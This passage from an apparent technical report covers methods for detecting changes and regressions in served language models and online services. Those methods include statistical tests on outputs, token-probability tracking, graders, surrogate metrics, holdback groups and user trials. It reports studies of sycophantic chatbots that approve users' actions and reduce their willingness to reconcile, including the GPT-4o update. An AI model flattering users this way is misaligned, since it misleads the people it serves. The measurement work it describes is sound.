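Here x and x′ are two independent answers from the old version, y and y′ are two from the new version, k measures how similar two answers are, and E is the average over many such pairs. The first two terms show how similar each version's answers are to one another, and the last shows how similar they are to the other version's answers. If the versions behave alike, the terms cancel and the distance is zero.

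Suppose the old version answers a question with "yes" 80 percent of the time and "no" 20 percent, while the new version does so 60 and 40 percent of the time. Let k be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they do not. Two answers from the old version match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two from the new version with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.56. The distance is

0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

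Longer answers rarely match exactly, so Gao and colleagues let k count the positions at which two answers have the same token. To check whether a distance is larger than chance would explain, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups many times, and calculate the distance for each split. If only 1 percent of the random splits produce a distance as large as the original, the versions probably differ.

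In simulations, models continued 25 passages from Wikipedia, with up to 50 tokens per answer. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against two kinds of altered model. One kind had less precise weights, a cost-saving step called quantization, and the other added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to its text. The test also used Wikipedia text to detect training on an unrelated subject. After a Llama model had only 42 steps of further training on program code, the test detected the change more than half the time.

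Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, the addresses where programs send requests to a model, that nine companies ran in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint was supposed to serve one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. At eleven of them, the distribution of answers differed from that of the published model. The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B were about as far from the original's as those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

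### Tracking token probabilities

Each of these audits cost less than a dollar, but an operator who wants to notice a change within hours has to repeat the test constantly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that checking one endpoint hourly with this test would cost $146 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with 14 cents for the paper's own method. That method sends the letter "x", requests one token in reply, and records the logarithms of the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly even between identical requests, partly because other requests in the same batch affect the rounding. The method therefore averages several readings and uses a test based on random splits to compare the averages.

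One study compared detection methods on 290 altered versions of five small models, some barely different from the original. Each method's score was the probability that it rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Tracking probabilities scored 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the MMD test, and could detect a change as small as one training step.

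Monitoring 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months turned up 37 suspected changes. When asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers did not reply and two declined to give details, so the number of false alarms is unknown. Only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned the probabilities.

A later method, from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text of the model's answers. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. It sets the temperature, which controls the randomness of the answers, to zero. On most prompts the model then always gives the same first token, even after a small change in the weights. On a tied prompt the first token varies from request to request, and a tiny change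 in the weights can make the model give the same one every time.

The researchers monitor five such prompts with three requests each. If two tokens are equally likely, all three requests return the same token with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4. The probability of this happening by chance on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1 percent, so identical results on every prompt are strong evidence that the model has changed. In 23 days, the method found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. The provider Together AI confirmed one of these changes in its public changelog. It had begun sending requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

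A company that runs its own model can see all of the model's output probabilities and test each group of servers separately. This kind of check would be well suited to finding faults in the serving code, such as Anthropic's three bugs of 2025, as long as the test prompts reached the faulty servers.

### What a test for change leaves open

A changed model can still pass these tests. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), three methods all reliably detected hidden instructions to ignore safety rules, but none reliably detected mildly quantized (8-bit) versions of two models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the MMD test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. It warns that a pass does not certify that the reseller serves the real model, because the test covers only the prompts tried.

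A detected change may not matter. One of the 37 suspected changes altered only the text attached to the tokens, not the probabilities, and Chauvin and colleagues consider it probably superficial. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their scores on programming tasks, and found that distance explained only about 39 percent of the variation in score differences (R² = 0.392). Some pairs were far apart but had similar scores, often because both endpoints failed nearly every task in different ways. For example, one endpoint wrote incorrect code, while a heavily quantized copy of the same model produced nonsense.

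A test for change is almost useless as a release check on new model weights, because it will raise an alarm whether the update is good or bad.

### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

An early attempt to measure whether a model had become worse shows how easily that question is confused with whether its behavior had changed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The first edition of the study asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called "a complete reversal".

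But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They argue that neither version could do the task and that only the habitual guess had changed. They distinguish a model's capability, which it acquires in its long initial training, from its behavior, which later and much cheaper training can change at any time.

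The current edition of the study uses 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. The June version of GPT-4 classified almost all of the numbers as composite. It had also stopped reasoning step by step, despite being prompted to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

Adding composites did not fully settle the matter, because the two teams chose different ones. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with small factors, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. About 67 percent of the composites in that range are divisible by 2 or 5 and can be identified by their last digit. A model that checked only the last digit and called every other number prime would score 100 percent on the primes and 67 percent on the composites, for an overall score of 84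 percent, the same as the March version's. This does not prove that GPT-4 used this shortcut. Chen and colleagues read eight of its answers and found the reasoning mostly sound, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that the model typically listed possible divisors without dividing by them.

The two teams also disagreed about program code. The study counted an answer as correct only if a computer could run it directly, and the June version often added text around the code. Narayanan and Kapoor criticized the study for not checking whether the code was correct. The added text does little harm to a person who copies the code out of the answer, but a program that runs the whole answer will fail. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such changes can break products built on a model. In an October 2023 summary, they wrote that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the same capability.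 The evidence therefore supports a large change in behavior, which hurt anyone who relied on the old behavior, but not a loss of mathematical ability.

### Test suites for particular tasks

A release test can avoid the prime-number trap by including questions with different right answers, wording them in several ways and reporting each task separately. Separate reporting matters because a change can improve results on one task and worsen them on another. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested five versions of a prompt on two small models, with 30 cases for each of three tasks. Stricter instructions about the output format made both models better at extracting data from text. But with general rules added to the user's prompt, one model correctly answered from supplied documents and cited them in 9 of 30 cases, down from 26.

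Commey recommends a fixed set of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run after every change. A set of this size will reveal a drop like the one from 26 to 9, but a loss of a few percent will be indistinguishable from random variation.

### Behavioral audits and recorded conversations

None of OpenAI's release checks for the April 2025 GPT-4o update covered sycophancy, a tendency that questions with one right answer cannot measure. An automated behavioral audit uses other language models to measure such tendencies. Engineers describe a scenario, such as a user who wants to stop taking a medication and hopes for approval. One model writes the user's messages over several turns, the version under test replies, and another model grades the finished conversation against written criteria. The engineers run the same scenarios on the old and new versions and compare the rates of bad behavior before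 any customer receives the update. However, if the first model adapts its messages to the replies, the two versions receive different messages, which may cause part of the measured difference between them.

Engineers can also build an evaluation from recorded conversations. They cut off each conversation before the model's last reply, have both versions write that reply, and grade the results. Both versions receive the same text, and real requests are more varied than invented ones. But an old version wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, so the method does not show how a whole conversation with the new version would go. Privacy rules may also limit which conversations a company can use.

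Both methods depend on the grader. Citing earlier research, Commey puts the correlation between model graders' scores and people's scores at roughly 0.70 to 0.85, though it varies greatly by task. A correlation does not show how many bad answers a grader misses, or whether it misses more from one version than from the other.

Suppose a grader flags 90 percent of bad answers and 5 percent of good ones, and the true share of bad answers rises from 10 to 12 percent. The share of flagged answers rises from

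0.9 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 13.5 percent

to 15.2 percent. The increase looks slightly smaller than it is, 1.7 points instead of 2, but the engineers still see that the new version is worse. Now suppose the new version's bad answers are more persuasive, so that the grader flags only 70 percent of them. The flagged share falls to

0.7 × 0.12 + 0.05 × 0.88 = 12.8 percent,

and the worse version appears to be the better one. More data would only make this wrong result look more certain.

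Such an error is plausible because the grader and the model under test are both language models. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software company FlowX.AI, argues that a model grader shares the blind spots of the model it grades, and that both may accept the same convincing falsehood. It recommends additional checks that use no language model, such as searching the source document for a number that the answer attributes to it. People should also check a sample of graded answers from each new version, because a grader that was accurate on one version may not be accurate on the next.

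### Noise, and how paired tasks reduce it

Even a perfect grader leaves the noise that comes from using a limited number of tasks. Suppose a company tests each version on 500 tasks and about 80 percent of the answers pass. The standard error of one pass rate, which is its typical deviation due to chance, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 1.8 percentage points.

The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is √2 times that of a single run, or 2.5 points. A measured drop of 3 points is therefore only 1.2 standard errors. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 24 percent of the time.

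With the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the company would need to measure a difference of about 5 points to call the result significant. It would detect a true drop of 3 points only about 22 percent of the time. To detect that drop 80 percent of the time, it would need about 3,000 tasks per version, by the sample-size formula for failed requests. Anthropic eventually found a drop of roughly this size, 3 percent, in Claude Code.

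The company can get much more out of 500 tasks by giving both versions the same ones and comparing the results task by task. In this invented example, the pass rate falls from 80 to 77 percent:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 375 | 25 |
| Old version fails | 10 | 90 |

The 465 tasks on which both versions pass or both fail reveal nothing about which is better. Only the other 35 matter. If the versions were equally good, each of these tasks would be as likely to favor one version as the other, like a coin toss. Chance would produce a split of 25 to 10, or a more uneven one, about 1.7 percent of the time. If b tasks favor the old version and c the new one, out of n in total, the standard error of the difference is

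√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n,

which is 1.2 points here instead of 2.5. Pairing helps because some tasks are hard for both versions and others easy for both, and this variation drops out of the comparison.

Pairing helps less if the answers vary a lot from one run to the next. If 65 tasks had favored the old version and 50 the new one, the drop would again be 3 points, but the standard error would be 2.1 points and the drop could easily be due to chance. The company can reduce this variation by running every task several times and averaging the results. But if none of the 500 tasks involves returning to an old session, no number of runs will reveal a fault like Claude Code's caching bug.

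### Small losses over many releases

A company that compares each version only with the one before it can lose a great deal of quality without a single failed test. Suppose each release is 1 percent worse than the last. After 20 releases,

0.99²⁰ = 0.82,

so about 82 percent of the original quality remains. The table applies this to a model that starts with a pass rate of 80 percent.

| Release | True pass rate | Loss since previous release | Loss since original version |
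|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.2 percent | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 76.1 percent | 0.8 points | 3.9 points |
| 10 | 72.4 percent | 0.7 points | 7.6 points |
| 20 | 65.4 percent | 0.7 points | 14.6 points |

With 500 unpaired tasks, a loss of 0.8 points is about a third of a standard error, so the test would report a significant decline only about 5 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent if nothing had changed. Even if the company measured every loss exactly, all 20 releases would pass under a rule that allows each to be up to 1 percent worse than the last.

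The remedy is to compare every release with a fixed reference version as well as with its predecessor. In the example, the seventh release is 5.4 points worse than the original, and even the unpaired test would be slightly more likely than not to detect that decline. The comparison with the previous version is still useful because it shows which release caused a sudden loss.

The company also has to set a limit on the total loss, for example 3 points below the reference, and require evidence that the new version stays within it. Suppose a release scores half a point lower than the reference. With the paired standard error of 1.2 points, the company can be 95 percent confident that the true loss is at most

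0.5 + 1.64 × 1.2 = 2.5 points,

so the release passes. With the unpaired standard error of 2.5 points, the true loss could be as high as 4.6 points. The release would then have to wait for more data, although a test that looked only for a significant decline would have let it through.

For serious harm, the company can set a limit that does not depend on any earlier version, such as a maximum number of dangerous answers per 10,000 conversations. Matching the reference version is not good enough if that version gave too many dangerous answers.

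### Limits for each type of request

*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (Wu and Xu, 2026) proposes written limits of this kind for serving code. Its "kernel contract" compares a fast serving program with a fixed reference program that runs the same weights. The contract sets separate limits for different types of request, such as long prompts or medical questions, and specifies what happens when the fast program exceeds one. The mildest violations are only logged. More serious ones stop the release or send the affected requests to a more precise program, and the worst trigger a return to the reference program.

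They tested nine configurations of the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Running a prompt in a batch of 50 instead of alone changed the likeliest next token on 1 percent of prompts. Computing one step of the model in a different way at low precision changed it on 8 percent. These changes occurred mainly on prompts where two tokens were nearly tied, the kind Chauvin and colleagues look for. Average scores could therefore stay almost the same. If a model is almost equally likely to refuse a dangerous request or comply with it, such a change could switch its response from one to the other.

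A limit on how much the probabilities may change makes sense only when the weights stay the same. For new weights, a company can still use the fixed reference and the separate limits, but it has to apply them to results, such as the share of answers that are correct or the share that are dangerous.

### Keeping the reference usable

A fixed reference version needs upkeep. If engineers replace the grader or change the criteria, they can no longer compare new scores with old ones, so they should store the reference version's answers and grade them again alongside the new model's. They can do this even after the company retires the reference version. They also need to add tasks as people find new uses for the model, and run the reference version on those tasks before the company retires it.

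The reference may also become outdated because the world has changed. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* tested policies for updating classifiers on 13 streams of changing data. When retraining was counted as no worse than a single wrong prediction, removing the canary, and with it the option of rollback, improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 streams. The classifiers were much simpler than language models, but the result shows that protecting an old version can do more harm than good when the right answers keep changing. A company that replaces its reference for this reason should record how much quality it has already lost, because comparisons with the new reference won't include that loss.

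## Experiments on short-term metrics and long-term effects

In an experiment on Microsoft's search engine Bing, a bug gave users very poor search results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, report that two of the company's main measures of success improved. Queries per user rose by more than 10 percent, and revenue per user by more than 30 percent.

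Users who did not find what they wanted searched again. They also clicked on more ads, because the ads looked relevant compared with the poor results. A canary release would have passed if it had been judged on queries and revenue, the surrogate metrics used as quick substitutes for the search engine's long-term success.

### How Bing changed its metric

Bing's long-term goal was a larger share of all searches. Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries per month into three factors:

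queries = users × (sessions / user) × (queries / session)

A session is a period of activity that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The experimenters set the number of users in each group, so that factor doesn't measure the effect of the change. The other two factors, sessions per user and queries per session, can move in opposite directions. Suppose worse search results raise queries per session by 15 percent and reduce sessions per user by 5 percent. Total queries still rise by about 9 percent, because 1.15 × 0.95 ≈ 1.09. If sessions per user later fall to 20 percent below their original level, total queries fall to 8 percent below theirs.

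Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its measure of success, since satisfied users return more often. But this metric is hard to use in a small canary, which is meant to expose few users. Although a longer trial makes most metrics more precise, the confidence interval for sessions per user hardly narrowed over 31 days, because the differences between users grew about as fast as the extra data could offset them. The experimenters needed more users per day instead.

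*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment that confirmed the explanation. Bing deliberately made its results less relevant. Users put more effort into rewriting their queries, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

A metric can also improve because the measurement has changed. In another Bing experiment, extra code slowed the page slightly after each click, and recorded clicks increased. Several browsers cancel the message that reports a click if the user leaves the page too quickly, and the delay gave more of these messages time to arrive.

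### Google's advertising experiments

More ads on a page bring more clicks at first, but users who see many poor ads may gradually learn to ignore them. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), a study by Google's search advertising team, calls this "ads blindness" and the opposite change "ads sightedness".

A long A/B test measures such learning together with the immediate effect of the change. If one group sees more ads for three months, its clicks differ from the control's partly because there are more ads on the page and partly because its users have changed how they respond to ads. The first effect is usually much larger, and it varies with the season and other updates. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found it practically impossible to remove this variation by calculation, so they changed the experiment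 in two ways.

The first was a "post-period", in which both groups see the same version after the test. Any difference that remains between them must come from what they experienced during the test. Bing had already run into the same lasting effect. After one 47-day experiment, its two groups of users kept behaving differently for about three weeks, which could have distorted the next experiment on them.

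A post-period gives no result until the test is over, so Google added a third group. Every day, it picked new users at random from a large pool that normally saw the old version and showed them the new version for that day only. These users and the long-term group saw the same pages on the same day and differed only in their histories. If the long-term group clicked on fewer ads, its users had learned to avoid them. Google identified users by cookies, small files that let a website recognize a browser, so anyone who deleted them would have counted as a new user.

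The team followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. After each change, users' willingness to click shifted quickly at first, then more slowly as it approached a new level, and the same learning rate fitted all ten cases. Whether willingness to click rose or fell depended on the quality of the ads users had previously seen or clicked on, including the quality of the pages the ads led to.

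Google used these results to build a model that predicts the long-term effect from short-term metrics. In 2011, it changed its ad ranking to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, although more ads would probably have looked better in a short A/B test. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users and the business.

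The model had little data to learn from, because each data point was a study lasting about three months. It predicted the effects of changes in ad quality well, but the team found page design changes much harder to understand.

### When a surrogate is valid

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for surrogates in medical trials in 1989. It requires that once the surrogate is known, the treatment provides no further information about the outcome:

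Y ⊥ W | S

Here W is the version a user receives, S is the surrogate, Y is the long-term outcome, and ⊥ means "is independent of". The condition fails if a new version affects the outcome in a way the surrogate does not reflect.

In this invented example, an online service gives advice. The surrogate is whether users are satisfied with the answer, and the outcome is whether their problem is solved a month later.

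| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 60 percent | 75 percent |
| Problem solved, among satisfied users | 80 percent | 70 percent |
| Problem solved, among other users | 50 percent | 40 percent |
| Problem solved, among all users | 68 percent | 62.5 percent |

With both versions, satisfied users are more likely than dissatisfied ones to have their problems solved. The new version satisfies more users but solves fewer problems, a result statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Prentice's condition fails here because a satisfied user's chance of having a problem solved depends on the version.

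The paradox has led to deaths in medicine. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug against irregular heartbeats, which are associated with death from heart disease. The drug reduced the irregular heartbeats and was approved, but later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions by the statistician Tyler VanderWeele that help to judge the danger:

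- Could the treatment harm the outcome directly, without passing through the surrogate? The new version in the example does this by giving worse advice.
- Could something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together? People with more free time, for instance, may both click more today and still be customers next year, without the clicks having kept them.
- Could the treatment raise the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate improves the outcome? A change might bring extra visits only from users who would have stayed anyway.

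*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the surrogate paradox. Users with higher surrogate values must tend to have better outcomes, the new version must not lower the surrogate, and the new version must not lead to worse outcomes among users with the same surrogate value. Operators can check only the second condition during a canary release, because the other two involve outcomes that have not happened yet.

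### The surrogate index

One surrogate rarely captures everything that matters. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a prediction of the long-term outcome. From past data, they estimate the average outcome of people with given surrogates s and given characteristics x, such as age:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

They then calculate this prediction for everyone in a new experiment and compare the two groups. If people were assigned to the groups at random, the estimated long-term effect is

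E[μ(S, X) | new version] − E[μ(S, X) | old version].

The method depends on three assumptions. The two groups must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. Prentice's condition must hold. Finally, people with the same surrogates and characteristics must have the same distribution of outcomes in the past data and in the new experiment.

If the index were built only from the invented advice service's past data, it would assign 80 percent to each satisfied user and 50 percent to each of the others. It would predict that the new version solves 72.5 percent of problems, 4.5 points more than the old one, when the true change is a loss of 5.5 points. Collecting more data of the same kind would not correct this error, and Athey and colleagues show that one cannot tell from the two data sets whether the assumptions hold.

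Using several surrogates can help. In one example, people who click on an informative ad often go on to buy the product, so clicks seem to predict sales. A clickbait ad also gets clicks, but from people who have no interest in the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website as a second surrogate would reduce this error.

The index worked well in a test on job training in California. Athey and colleagues set aside the long-term results for one location, Riverside, and estimated them from Riverside's first six quarters of data and the records of three other locations. The estimated effect on employment over nine years was close to the measured effect, and its standard error was 35 percent smaller. All four locations had offered similar programs, which makes the third assumption more plausible.

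### Netflix's test of the index

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, tested the method on 200 past Netflix experiments, which compared 1,098 new versions of the company's personalization algorithms with controls. The researchers used the first 14 days of a metric to predict its daily average over 63 days, and checked whether the prediction led to the same launch decision as the full 63 days of data. Their rule was to launch a version only if its effect was positive and statistically significant.

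The two decisions agreed about 95 percent of the time, largely because most new versions made no clear difference. Of the versions that would have been launched based on the index, 79 percent also passed on the 63-day data (the precision). Of all the versions that passed on the 63-day data, only 65 percent would have been launched based on the index (the recall). Together, these three figures imply that about 10 percent of all versions passed on the 63-day data, so never launching anything would have agreed with the long-term decision about 90 percent of the time.

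Using the index never led to the launch of a version that the 63-day data showed to be significantly worse. Zhang and colleagues argue that Netflix would gain more from running many short experiments than it would lose through the index's errors. With a recall of 65 percent, Netflix would need about 53 percent more experiments to find the same improvements, and shortening experiments from two months to two weeks would make room for far more than that.

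Netflix launched a version only if there was evidence of an improvement, whereas a canary release usually passes unless there is evidence of harm. Under Netflix's rule, using an index that misses 35 percent of real improvements is cautious, because the missed versions are not launched. If the index missed the same share of harmful changes, a canary relying on it would let those changes through. Netflix's test did not measure the share of harmful changes that the index misses.

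The comparison was also fairly easy, because the 14 days made up 22 percent of the period the index predicted. Harm that takes a year to develop would not have appeared in either figure.

### Why past releases may not predict a new kind of harm

In a workshop summarized by Sigerson and colleagues, 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities generally agreed that an index works well only for experiments like those used to build it. An index built on changes to notifications, for example, may mislead when a company changes how it ranks content. At Netflix, *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) evaluated a new metric on 123 past tests chosen for their similarity to the tests in which it would later be used.

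Deliberate attempts to improve a surrogate can also destroy its predictive value. One participant gave the example of a company that finds that users active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seventh day, more users will be active on that day, but their activity will no longer indicate that they will stay. OpenAI ran a similar risk with GPT-4o when it trained the model on users' ratings and then relied partly on users' approval in an A/B test.

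The records contain few examples of serious harm, because companies usually stop an experiment that is going badly and so seldom learn how its effects would have developed. Anyone using an index trained on the experiments that continued has to assume that it predicts losses as well as gains. The index's confidence interval may be narrow even if this assumption is wrong, because the interval covers only chance variation.

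### Novelty effects and slow effects

Users may try a new feature out of curiosity and then lose interest, which statisticians call a novelty effect. The opposite, a primacy effect, occurs when experienced users do worse at first because they are used to the old version. At Pinterest, an experiment with notification badges initially raised the number of daily users by 7 percent, but the gain later shrank to 2.5 percent.

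Many apparent trends in the first days of an experiment are due to chance. Kohavi and colleagues calculated how much the measured difference between two versions varies over a 21-day experiment when the versions do not actually differ. After two days, it has a 55 percent chance of lying outside the range that will contain 95 percent of the final results. Operators can reduce real novelty effects by excluding the first week or looking only at new users, but a two-day canary ends before the first week is over, and there are few new users.

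Other effects grow with time. Participants in the workshop reported that changes in how social media platforms rank content can take about a month to reach half of their full effect on the number of daily users. If the effect starts at zero and approaches its final size at a steady rate, the share visible after t days is

1 − 2^(−t/30).

The effect reaches 4.5 percent of its full size after two days, 15 percent after a week and 77 percent after 63 days. The sample-size formula for failed requests squares the difference, so operators would need almost 500 times as many users to detect the effect after two days as to detect the full effect.

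The music service Pandora measured such slow growth directly. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that divided almost 35 million listeners into nine groups, which heard different amounts of advertising for 21 months. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months.

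However, effects rarely change direction. Microsoft's researchers could not find an experiment in which novelty or primacy had turned a significant gain into a significant loss, or the reverse. Most of the workshop's participants did not consider reversals a common problem, and they suspected that the published literature exaggerates them because they are interesting. They acknowledged that there is little systematic evidence.

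The known exceptions include changes in content quality. When YouTube ranked videos it classified as "trashy" lower, viewing time was 0.5 percent lower than in the comparison group after three weeks but higher after three months. When Facebook began to send only relevant notifications, people spent less time on the service at first but more after a year. An update to a language model also changes the quality of what users receive, so it may resemble these exceptions more than it resembles a typical website change.

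### Holdback groups

A holdback group, which many companies call a holdout, is a set of users who keep the old version for months after everyone else has received the new one. This reverses the proportions of a canary release. Because most users have the new version, the holdback cannot protect them from slow harm, but it can reveal it.

Facebook used such a group to study its filters against low-quality content. It switched off several filters for a randomly chosen group of users. The filters against clickbait and pages built mainly to carry ads had the largest effects. After one month, these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. A one-month test would have suggested that the filters reduced activity.

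Some holdbacks cover many changes at once. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook keep a group out of all their experiments to measure the changes' combined longer-term effect. This group can show a gradual decline over 20 releases, but not which release caused it.

Engineers have to maintain the old version for a holdback, and its users go without improvements, so companies tend to reserve holdbacks for their most important changes. For a language model, the company would also have to keep the old weights running on its chips and decide whether to give the holdback group safety fixes, which would mean the group no longer had quite the old version.

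### A four-week trial of chatbot use

Experiments on AI use have begun to measure outcomes that usage figures and ratings do not cover. Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

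The first edition of the study reported that voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage shrank among heavy users. The revised edition found no significant effect of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse results on all four measures. This does not show that heavy use harmed them, because lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often.

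With about 327 people per mode, the trial could detect a difference of roughly

√(16 / 327) = 0.22

standard deviations with 80 percent power, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for participants' answers at the start. It could easily have missed a smaller effect. All participants used a chatbot, so the trial also cannot show whether using one makes people lonelier than not using one.

### Trials of sycophantic advice

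Sycophancy can affect people within a single conversation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 language models approved of users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants read answers about an invented conflict. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

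After the live conversation, participants who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also considered its answers better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A/B tests of chatbots collect this kind of feedback, which here favored the version that made people less willing to reconcile. The experiment measured intentions immediately after the conversation, so it does not show how many relationships suffered.

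### Trials of skill loss

Trials that measure skill have to test people without the AI system, because people who still have it may do well without having learned anything. As in Google's post-period, both groups are then under the same conditions and differ only in their earlier experience.

*Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey during mathematics lessons. One group practiced with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 and scored 48 percent higher on the exercises than students without it. On a later exam without any help, this group scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had the chatbot. The chatbot group did not think they had learned less, so their complaints would not have revealed the problem. Another group used a version that gave hints, prepared with teachers, instead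 of answers. This group scored 127 percent higher in practice, and its exam results did not differ significantly from those of students without AI.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar Python library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was small and covered a single session, so it does not show whether the gap in quiz scores would last.

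Both trials studied people learning something new, and the evidence that experts lose existing skills is weaker. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced AI for colonoscopies (bowel examinations). In examinations without AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before the centers introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study wasn't randomized, so changes in patients or workload between the two periods may explain part of the drop.

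### What a two-day canary could have shown

Some of these harms take months to develop, while others are present from the first hour but aren't measured by the usual metrics. The table is based on the assumption that operators know which harm to look for.

| Harm | Detectable in two days? | Measurement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bing's poor search results | yes | people's judgments of the results |
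| Effect of sycophantic advice on users' judgment | yes | a survey about the conflict, not about the answer |
| Failure to learn from a task | partly | a test without the AI system |
| Learned avoidance of ads | hardly | a comparison with users new to the change, over months |
| Fewer return visits | hardly | a large group followed for months |
| Loneliness caused by chatbot use | no | surveys over a long period, including people without a chatbot |

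A canary could collect enough data to study sycophantic advice. The live experiment had about 400 people in each group. A canary with 100,000 conversations a day could reach that number in one day if 0.4 percent of those conversations concerned a personal conflict and ended with a completed survey. The control group would need the same survey, and operators would have to check that both groups answered it equally often, since users who feel flattered may be more willing to reply.

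## Canary groups that do not represent everyone, and harm in small groups

A canary group can miss a harm because its members differ from other users. Even a representative group can miss a harm that affects only a few users, because the average hardly changes. Operators can prevent systematic differences by choosing the group at random, but affected users will still be about as rare in the group as in the population.

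### How the group differs from other users

Teams choose many canary groups for convenience. A region that receives a release first has its own languages, laws and popular devices. In a large fleet, some machines are overloaded or run a different kernel, so Google warns that differences between the canary and the control may come from the machines as well as the change. Employees know the product unusually well and may use internal builds, which helped hide Claude Code's caching bug at Anthropic. Volunteers select themselves, so they may also differ from other users.

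Stavova, Ukrop and colleagues (2018), in *A large-scale comparative study of beta testers and standard users*, compared about 77,000 devices of volunteers who tested early versions of ESET's security software with about 499,000 devices of standard users. The two groups had similar hardware, and only 52 of the standard users' devices had a combination of processor speed, memory and Windows version that no tester had. The groups differed much more by country. Iran accounted for 16.2 percent of standard users but 3.0 percent of testers, and the United States for 10.1 and 2.0 percent. These testers could probably reveal a crash on an unusual computer but were less suited to finding translation errors.

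About 5 percent of the users also answered questions about themselves. Testers were younger on average than standard users, were more often IT technicians, and rated their computer skills higher. The standard users included 109 women aged 71 to 80 with a college education. At the same rate, the testers would have included about 25 such women, but they included none. Statistical weighting cannot fill this gap, because it can only give more weight to people in the sample.

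### Correcting for volunteers

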